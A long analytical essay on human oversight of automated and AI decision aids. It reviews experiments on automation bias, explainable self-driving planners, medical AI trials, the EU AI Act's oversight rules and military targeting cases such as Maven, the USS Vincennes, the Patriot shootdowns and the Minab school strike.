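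Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, made the explanation part of how the car chooses its path. The car's planner compares 146 possible paths and picks the one most like human driving. They replaced the last layer of the planner's network with a classifier that assigns probabilities to concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". A new final layer then scores each path using only those probabilities. The planner therefore uses the concepts shown on the driver's screen to choose the path. In simulation, the modified planner drove about as well as the original.

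On a private track, a self-driving car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the screen showed "approaching stopped vehicle". The team removed the cone, and the car still stopped in the same place. The message correctly gave the planner's reason for stopping, but there was no vehicle ahead.

Another case shows how an explanation can expose a danger. The car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the "close to cyclist" reading stayed below 1 per cent. The driver noticed this and began to approach more slowly. The team later found that the planner received no information about cyclists. It had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system had stopped the car. From the car's behaviour alone, the planner would have seemed to be working.

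Kenny and colleagues then showed 100 people recordings from public roads in Las Vegas and tested them with a version of SAGAT. Half the scenes contained surprising behaviour, such as an unnecessary stop. One group saw the explanations, and the other saw information about the car's motion. In the surprising scenes, explanations raised scores by 1.29 standard deviations for perception, 1.00 for comprehension and 0.61 for projection. On projection, the average person with explanations did better than about 73 per cent of those without. Explanations had no significant effect in the unsurprising scenes.

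These are large effects, but the questions were about the car's inputs, the reasons for its actions, and what it would do if something changed. A person could answer all of them correctly without knowing whether a pedestrian was about to step off the kerb. A safety driver also had control during the Las Vegas recordings, while the planner ran in the background. The experiment is strong evidence that explanations help people understand a machine, but it provides little evidence about whether those people understand the road better.

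Concepts can be built into the decision and still be inaccurate. When the classifier reported a concept, it was right only 23 per cent of the time on average. Kenny and colleagues argue that such errors are useful because they reveal what the planner has failed to learn. That is true for an engineer, or for a driver who can see that the road is empty, but it is less reassuring for a user who relies on the screen because she can't see the scene herself.

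The problem is more acute with language models. A model that recommends a turn can also write good arguments for it that played no part in producing the recommendation. The officer could test for this much as the team tested the cone, by telling the model that the trawler is fishing and asking again. If the model had given the trawler's freedom to manoeuvre as a main reason and still recommends the same turn, that reason probably did not determine the recommendation.

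A fluent paragraph also makes omissions harder to spot. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, a missing symbol left a gap on the chart, and students still missed more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations. A paragraph that leaves out the trawler has no such gap, so it could raise the officer's confidence without improving her chance of catching the mistake. The experiments with charts and labels can't show how often this would happen.

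### Reading time and missing facts

Explanations take time to read. The 34 navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display showed its reasoning. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, students took 3.6 seconds longer to reach a correct decision with extra information than without it (17.8 seconds compared with 14.2). A ship at 12 knots travels about 22 metres in that time, which seldom matters, but a car at 110 kilometres an hour travels 110 metres.

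But more information doesn't always take longer to use. Students in the same experiment decided faster with the large amount of extra information than with the medium amount (15.7 seconds against 19.9), probably because the fuller charts showed the calculation and they didn't have to reconstruct it. Designers can make extra information easier to read, but they have to test the display to find out whether they succeeded.

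Even a well-designed explanation can't cover things the system doesn't represent. The safety driver noticed that the planner was failing to detect cyclists because the screen had a reading for cyclists and the driver could see one on the track. If the designers had never included cyclists as a concept, the screen would have looked normal as the car approached.

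## Wrong output, missing context and human judgement

Software can make a wrong recommendation because it misread its data. It can also read all the data correctly and still give bad advice because it has no record of a fact that should decide the matter. Organisations usually rely on the operator to catch both problems. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested how often people catch wrong output. They have argued for even longer about whether people improve decisions when they overrule a calculation.

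### Automation bias

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who worked with NASA, coined the term "automation bias" for relying on automated output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to an error of omission, in which the ship's officer misses a small boat because the software did not flag it. It can also lead to an error of commission, in which she follows a recommended turn across the trawler's nets even though the trawler's lights show that it is fishing.

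In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment for NASA in which 80 students operated a simplified flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons when they passed marked points on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters had told them that the aid was sometimes wrong but the gauges were always accurate.

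The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed only 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. They could have checked each instruction against an instrument they knew to be perfect, so this is hard to defend as sensible trust in a good tool. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

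Skitka then tried some remedies on another 144 students. Neither adding a second crew member nor adding the word "verify" to every instruction made a difference to either kind of error. Students whose training explained automation bias followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Telling students that they must check every instruction did not significantly reduce either kind of error.

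Professional pilots also make errors when using automation. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But trying to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. When describing their decisions, pilots also tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that weren't there.

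### Checking without seeing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) showed in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that making people check automated advice isn't enough to stop them from following it when it is wrong.

Experimenters trained 56 engineering students to look after the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. When an alarm signalled a fault, the student had to find it and order the right repair. Fourteen students did this by themselves. The other 42 had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and for some of them it also recommended actions or carried them out. The experimenters warned these students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis. To do so, a student clicked on readings such as a tank level or a flow rate, which each appeared for ten seconds, and the computer logged every click.

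The students opened about 93.5 per cent of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students accepted. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the mistake had spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it had kept to their normal pace.

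About as many students made the error with the aid that only diagnosed faults (6 of 14) as with the versions that also recommended actions (7 of 14) or carried them out (5 of 14). The groups are too small to rule out a difference. Still, a wrong description of the situation can evidently cause automation bias even when the aid recommends nothing.

In a follow-up with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis, six of them without opening all the necessary readings. Of the other five, four could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal when it had been much lower. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

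Those four students had failed at perception, the first of Endsley's levels, although their click logs showed a complete check. An auditor who relied on such logs would conclude that they had supervised the system properly.

Seeing the aid fail beforehand made students more careful. Two of the 44 students who had seen it fail accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. The size of this benefit is uncertain because there were only 11 errors altogether.

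The aid still improved accuracy overall in the first experiment. Students diagnosed nearly all of the 18 ordinary faults correctly with it, compared with about 91 per cent without it. Including the fault that the aid got wrong, they were right about 98 per cent of the time with it and 91 per cent without it. If people kept accepting wrong diagnoses at the same rate, the aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before it caused more mistakes than it prevented. That calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which would be wrong if the aid tended to fail on the most dangerous faults.

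### Doctors and wrong advice

Doctors have made similar errors in experiments with artificial intelligence. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

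Doctors given error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for doctors given some recommendations with planted errors. Both groups saw sound recommendations for the other three cases. If the whole difference came from the cases with altered recommendations, the errors lowered accuracy on those cases by about 29 percentage points. The trial had no group without AI, so it compares wrong advice only with right advice and can't show whether the doctors would have done better with none.

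Later models make fewer mistakes than the one in that trial, but doctors may also check them less. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of one remedy with 72 doctors and a newer version of ChatGPT. Some doctors saw a figure for the model's general accuracy and, beside each recommendation, a traffic light set partly by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw the recommendations alone. Such a warning depends on the other models not making the same mistake as the first.

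Dratsch and others found the largest effects, in an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Users would probably soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong so often, so these figures are a poor guide to how many mistakes to expect in a clinic.

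Some of this deference may have nothing to do with automation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and others, who gave doctors advice written by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the doctors significantly less accurate under either label, so people defer to colleagues too. However, a mistake in a widely used program can mislead every hospital that has bought it, rather than the single department a mistaken colleague would mislead.

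There is also evidence that automation bias is weaker in real work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In five of the nine, the participants were online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where the researchers could not tell from doctors' notes whether the doctor had used the chatbot. This suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's output, but it also means the chatbot had no detectable effect on their decisions.

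*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answer. After allowing for differences in background, Kahn and colleagues estimated that wrong AI advice made cadets switch to the wrong answer about 8 per cent of the time, and the public about 18 per cent. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but they were also already better at the task.

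The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would mean that distrust was a bigger problem than trust. That figure is probably misleading, because it seems to cover all the easy trials with AI advice, including those in which people had already chosen the right answer and had no reason to switch. About 45 per cent of the public sample's 3,510 easy trials, or 1,580, came with AI advice, which is close to the 1,592 trials the paper uses to calculate its percentage.

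### When the output is accurate

Suppose the officer's screen shows a small boat, stopped, a mile and a half to port, and marks it as harmless. The boat's position and the forecast that the two vessels will not collide are both correct, but the boat's engine has failed and the people in it are waving for help. The law of the sea obliges ships to help people in danger. The officer needs contextual judgement to recognise that she now has to respond to an emergency. Contextual judgement is deciding what a situation means and requires, using facts, purposes and norms that the system's data do not contain.

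She can still look at the boat herself, but the system can make her less likely to, partly through its categories. If a screen sorts vessels into dangerous and harmless, those labels describe only the threat to her ship. After a year of using it, she may take "harmless" to mean that the boat needs no attention, and never ask whether its crew are safe. Similarly, a doctor given probabilities for a fixed list of diseases could choose among them and miss that the patient's real trouble is that he can't afford his medicine. Researchers have tested this effect much less than the effect of wrong advice.

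Designers also have to choose something they can measure, and it may be a poor proxy for what matters. Obermeyer and colleagues documented a case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). American hospitals used a program to identify patients who needed extra care. The program predicted each patient's future medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. A nurse who checked the predicted costs against the bills would not have detected this bias.

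The pace of the system also matters, because people need time to notice context. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice. Half the images had a time limit, and on these the experts relied on the AI more. They did not abandon correct judgements more often under time pressure, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. A system that gives a recommendation in seconds can create the same pressure if a supervisor starts to ask why the officer takes longer.

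Finally, overriding a system can be riskier for the operator than following it. An officer who has an accident after following the system can point to its recommendation, but if she overrode it, she has to explain why. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. Facing an inquiry is a much stronger deterrent than extra effort on a screen, so the effect at work could be larger. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation may tell people, through its standing procedures, to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, in which case retraining the operator will not help.

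### The broken leg and the formula

*Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by the psychologist Paul Meehl, contains the classic example of a missing fact. A formula gives a 90 per cent probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data behind it, but anyone who hears the news should ignore the formula and predict that he will stay at home.

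Meehl's book reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with simple statistical ones, on questions such as who would succeed in training or return to prison. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the experts or more so. Meehl did not conclude that people should feel free to overrule formulas.

Grove and colleagues confirmed the pattern in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of studies, while experts did substantially better in only 6 to 16 per cent. Experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. This counts against the argument that human judgement helps because people pick up context, since an interview is where they would be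 expected to do so.

On a yes-or-no question, overriding a formula makes a wrong answer right and a right answer wrong, so it helps only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases that the person picks. Suppose a formula is right about 900 patients out of 1,000. A doctor overrides it for 60 of them, and it was wrong about 20 of those. Her overrides are much better than random, because the formula is wrong about a third of the patients she chose and only a tenth of patients in general. But she has corrected 20 answers and made 40 wrong, so the number of correct answers falls to 880, even though she will accurately remember 20 patients for whom she was right to override the formula.

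Dawes, Faust and Meehl wrote in 1989 that clinicians who are free to make exceptions apparently find too many of them. Something similar happens in hiring. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman and two colleagues studied 15 firms that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation ended up with workers who left sooner.

A broken leg is an unusually good reason to override a formula, because anyone can verify it and it almost certainly prevents a trip to the cinema. The people waving from the boat are the same kind of reason. Most overrides probably rest on something weaker, such as a feeling that an applicant seems keen. An organisation could therefore ask people who override a system to name the fact they are relying on, and later check how often such facts were real and decisive. The form would have to be short, or it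 would further discourage people from disagreeing with the system.

The evidence for formulas also doesn't show whether they were predicting the right thing. In these studies, somebody had already chosen an outcome and recorded whether it happened, and the experts and the formula both tried to predict it. The results support the formula's predictions of that outcome, but they don't test whether it was the right outcome to predict. The hospital program went wrong because costs were the wrong thing to predict.

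### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured the contributions of context and AI separately. They had 227 professional radiologists each assess chest X-rays from past patients under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's disease probabilities, with the patient's history, and with both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was trained on about 250,000 X-rays and had no access to the history.

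The patient's history made the radiologists more accurate, but the AI's predictions did not on average, even though they were more accurate than those of 78 per cent of the radiologists. Predictions made with high confidence improved the radiologists' accuracy, while uncertain ones reduced it. The AI also helped radiologists who were uncertain and made those who were confident less accurate.

More information can't make a perfect reasoner's decisions worse on average, so the radiologists must have used the AI's predictions badly. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen for themselves. Treating them as independent caused the harm, since too little weight alone would only have made the AI less useful than it could be.

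Suppose a patient has a 20 per cent chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it, which makes the odds even. The AI then reports pneumonia because of the same shadow. If she counts this report as new evidence of the same strength, the odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. But if the AI responded only to the shadow, the probability should stay at 50 per cent. A fusion system makes the same mistake when it counts one helicopter crew's report twice.

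The finding that radiologists trust AI too little is compatible with the experiments on automation bias, because someone can give a system too little weight on average and still give it too much when it is wrong. Following wrong advice isn't always a sign of bias. A radiologist who is right 80 per cent of the time and cannot check an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time should follow it, and will then share all its mistakes. This reasoning doesn't apply to Skitka's students, who could check the advice against perfect gauges.

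Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct the errors, hospitals should send most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help. They measured accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most chest diseases have no definitive test. The experiment is still the best direct evidence that context has value, and it also shows that giving an expert good predictions doesn't ensure better judgement.

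### Whether context stays out of machines' reach

The history in that experiment counted as context only because the AI did not have it. Logistics and privacy law kept it from the AI, and a current language model could read the same notes in seconds. An argument for human judgement based on the inputs the software lacks today may therefore no longer hold for the next version.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 doctors diagnose written cases with or without help from a language model. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports, the median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

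In that trial, the model was given its facts. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a harder test, which the company published as a study in *Science*. A system called MAI-DxO and a group of general physicians had to diagnose simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent. A system that asks questions can discover a broken leg that nobody thought to enter, so these results weaken the claim that only people can look for missing context.

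Simulated cases leave much untested, however. Someone has already recognised a medical problem and chosen a case with a known answer. A real patient may leave out an embarrassing symptom, misremember when the pain began, or look much worse than the notes suggest. Real tests take time, and some cause harm. The right decision may also depend on what the patient wants, since a 90-year-old may prefer not to have an operation that the diagnosis would normally call for. Because the doctors and the system worked separately, the comparison can't show how well a doctor would notice the system's mistakes.

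Software could eventually take in any of these facts. It could be trained to recognise people waving in footage from a ship's camera, and it could ask the patient of 90 what she wants. But designers have to foresee what kinds of fact might matter, or build a system that asks good open questions and can act on unexpected answers. A person who is present takes in some of those facts without anyone having planned for it. This probably helps an officer who can look out of the window a great deal, but does little for a radiologist who sees only the image and the notes.

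### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select staff. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. To a degree that suits the circumstances, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

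- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is malfunctioning;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves that date to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

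Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system, but sets no minimum for how many of its mistakes they must catch. The students in the space-capsule experiment met most of Article 14's conditions. They understood the equipment, had heard that the aid could be wrong, could check every diagnosis and were free to reject it, yet 18 of 42 accepted the wrong one. Requiring awareness of automation bias is sensible, since explaining the bias was the only remedy that worked in Skitka's experiment, but the students who received the explanation still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions.

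For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, the Act normally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka found no benefit from a second crew member, but her crews sat at the same screen and shared the work, so each could leave the checking to the other. Separate checks should catch more mistakes, provided that the second person doesn't see the first one's answer. A provider could test this by mixing known false matches into the daily work and counting how many get through. The test would also let overseers see the system fail. In the space-capsule experiment, seeing failures made people much less likely to accept the next mistake.

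## Military command and targeting

The AI Act exempts purely military systems, so armed forces decide for themselves, within the laws of war, how far commanders may rely on software. The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which hosts the Marines' ODIN reporting tool and helps staffs choose targets.

### What Maven does

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to label objects in drone video, and the software company Palantir later built it into a system for directing operations. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, the system takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared sensors and intercepted signals. Image-recognition software finds and classifies objects. On screen, yellow boxes mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones.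 Another program proposes weapons for each target.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises. Analysts review the images the software highlights. They can then send a target up the chain of command for approval and on to a firing unit, and later store their damage assessment in the same system.

Maven therefore covers three of the four stages of automation. It acquires information, analyses it and recommends actions, while people approve the attack and carry it out. Because Maven recommends actions as well as displaying the situation, the research on recommendations applies to it as much as the research on displays.

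Use of the Maven Smart System grew quickly in 2026. A senior Pentagon official said that it had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Tom's Hardware reported more than 20,000 active users in March, so the two counts are probably based on different definitions of a user. In March the deputy defense secretary ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, which gives it stable funding. The Pentagon's AI chief said that by September it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). An agreement of 1 October opened it to every Marine Corps command (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

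Much of the growth came during the war with Iran, which began on 28 February. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day. He also said AI helps military leaders make better decisions faster, and called the result "magic on the battlefield".

### Speed without a test of understanding

The gains in speed and staffing are large. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq War that had more than 2,000. However, she compares exercises with a war, and her comparison covers the cells' efficiency but not how often they chose the wrong target.

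The count of 13,000 targets has the same limit, because it includes any strikes on the wrong building.

The Pentagon has not published any comparison of what commanders know, or how well they choose targets, with and without Maven. There is a little public evidence about the software's own accuracy. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven had identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in tests, compared with 84 per cent for analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps. The software has probably improved a good deal since those tests.

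Anthony Pfaff, of the US Army War College, watched the corps experiment with AI for four years. In *Fighting with Data* (2026), he says that staffs now spend less time assembling the picture and more time testing what it means. If so, they may well understand more than their predecessors did. But they may also understand less because they no longer assemble the picture themselves, as in the route-finding experiment by Endsley and Kiris. Pfaff did not measure what the staffs knew, so his account can't show which effect was larger.

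Army leaders also hope to use the time Maven saves so that a firing unit can make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people split this work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 seconds if two people had to check each target. In the space-capsule experiment, the students who caught the aid's mistake were those who had slowed down.

### Soldiers answering a commander's questions

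One experiment did test soldiers with and without AI, though with a different program. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (2025), Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues gave 29 German soldiers 50 news articles. All the articles mentioned Syria and poison gas, but only about a third were directly useful for analysing the 2017 attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. The soldiers had 25 minutes to answer a commander's questions about the attack and five more to judge how likely various statements were.

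Of the 29 soldiers, 14 had a program that answered questions in sentences, summarised the articles, and labelled names and places, and 15 had an ordinary keyword search. Seven experienced analysts did the same task with a keyword search and no time limit, and their answers served as the standard for comparison.

Soldiers with the AI scored higher overall, and their judgements of probability were closer to the experts'. The benefit came mainly from questions answerable with a few facts. On questions that required an argument, or where the sources were ambiguous, the AI made no significant difference. Soldiers who used it were no more confident than the others. This is mildly reassuring, because a tool that raised confidence on the ambiguous questions without improving the answers would be dangerous.

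Two questions were tricks. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, and the right answer was none. The program got both wrong because it always found a passage that seemed to contain an answer. A newer model might do better.

The soldiers could consult the program while they answered, so their scores measure what a soldier and a program can produce together, not what the soldier would know an hour later without the program. The soldiers had to stop after 30 minutes whether or not they had AI, so comparing their time with the nearly four hours the experts took doesn't support Nitzl and colleagues' suggestion that AI saves time.

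### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air passenger flight took off from Bandar Abbas and headed towards it. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The US military's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, had recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system that showed the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members had reported that it was descending towards them, and one had reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

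Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major part. The crew expected an attack, and once someone had called the aircraft an F-14, they interpreted later information to fit that identification. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was watching the same aircraft and judged it was not a threat.

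The system described the aircraft correctly, but the people reading the display misperceived it. The display's design made this mistake easier, because the large screens in front of the senior officers did not show altitude. To find out whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read its altitude from a small display and compare it with earlier readings. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended putting altitude on the large screens and looking into a marker for ascending or descending aircraft. A little more processing might have saved the airliner. The Navy's TADMUS programme later tested displays meant to prevent such mistakes.

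### The Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 Iraq War, crews of American Patriot air-defence missiles correctly read screens that showed wrong information. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both men aboard. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The system's criteria for such missiles covered types from around the world, and nobody had narrowed them to the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment was also malfunctioning, probably because of a power failure.

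The crew had about a minute to decide. Their contact with headquarters was only indirect, so they had no wider picture of the air traffic to compare with their own screen. Their training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. On 2 April, Patriot missiles also destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot.

The machine misidentified the object, and the error affected the decision because the crew had no independent way to check the classification. Even an attentive person may follow a wrong classification in that position.

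In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, while only nine Iraqi missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending. With so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, even a very accurate classifier will produce a worrying share of false alarms. A classifier that mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile and recognised all nine real missiles would raise about 13 alarms, four of them for friendly aircraft.

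The task force recommended giving operators more control over a system that ran largely automatically. More control would help if the operators also had better information, but a crew with more authority and the same screen would still have seen a missile.

### 7 October 2023

Israel watched the Gaza border with cameras, radar and other sensors, and intercepted communications inside Gaza. Hamas still surprised Israel on 7 October 2023, when attackers crossed the border in dozens of places, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

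In February 2025, the Israeli military published findings from its investigations into the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. For years, its intelligence directorate had held information about a Hamas plan for a large-scale invasion but had dismissed the plan as unrealistic. Senior officers believed that Hamas wanted calm and that earlier fighting had deterred it. The night before the attack, analysts noticed several unusual signs, including Hamas members activating Israeli SIM cards in their phones. Officers discussed the signs and found harmless explanations for them.

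People had perceived the relevant facts but misjudged what they meant, so the failure was in comprehension and projection. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as identifying a vehicle, has a right answer that more data can help to find. A mystery, such as what an enemy intends, may stay uncertain however much data arrives. In this case, the reason for activating the SIM cards was a mystery, although their number was a puzzle.

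A calculation with invented figures shows how the officers' belief could have led them to dismiss good data. Suppose such signs appear on every night before an attack and on one ordinary night in 20, so they are 20 times as likely before an attack. Two officers see the same signs and reason correctly from them. The first, who initially put the chance of an attack tomorrow at 1 in 10,000, should raise it to about 0.2 per cent and will probably take no action. The second, who started at 1 in 100, should raise it to about 17 per cent and wake the troops.

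The failure looks simpler in hindsight than it was, because armies collect many plans that their enemies never carry out. The military was also investigating itself. Still, if the investigators' account is right, more sensors would probably not have prevented the surprise.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of the causes is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The Pentagon's report was still secret in mid-October. Officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans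 to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

The building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 walls separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The target data still described it as military. One analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Intercept (2026) also reported, from its own sources, that the strike relied on long-outdated coordinates. According to a legal analysis in Just Security, officers reportedly did not check the data against current images.

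The school's old classification was entered into Maven with those of other possible targets, and Maven recommended the school as a target for the first day. Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why they expected this. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software.

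The first failure was an outdated record of what the building was. The satellite images were correct, but nobody had used them to update the record, so better image recognition would have helped only if someone had applied it to images of the school. The second failure was that people wrongly believed the system included a check, which gave them less reason to look at the images themselves.

It is unclear how much automation was to blame, since the outdated label could also have gone unnoticed in a paper file. But staff used to spend hours preparing target lists, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes, which left fewer chances for someone to notice a football pitch. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and the team did not review the site. The officials did not know whether a review would have stopped the strike.

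After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence on a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some.

### Suchman's objection

The label on the school was wrong by the US military's own definitions. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University makes a more radical criticism that applies even when software uses those definitions perfectly. She argues that claims of accuracy confuse hitting the chosen target with choosing a legitimate one. A better guidance system makes a missile more likely to hit the selected house, but it doesn't help establish whether the people inside are fighters.

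Searching for an enemy requires first deciding who counts as one, but Suchman says military writers use "situational awareness" as if the enemy were already out there and more information would reveal him. Where fighters wear no uniform, armed forces have relied on people's associations and patterns of movement to decide who is an enemy. Drone video suits this approach because it records movement, and software can then search for movements that seem abnormal. The people who trained an early version of Maven labelled 150,000 images using 38 categories. Suchman asks what made a vehicle an "ISIS pickup truck". More video will yield more matches for the category, but it won't show whether the category picks out the right people.

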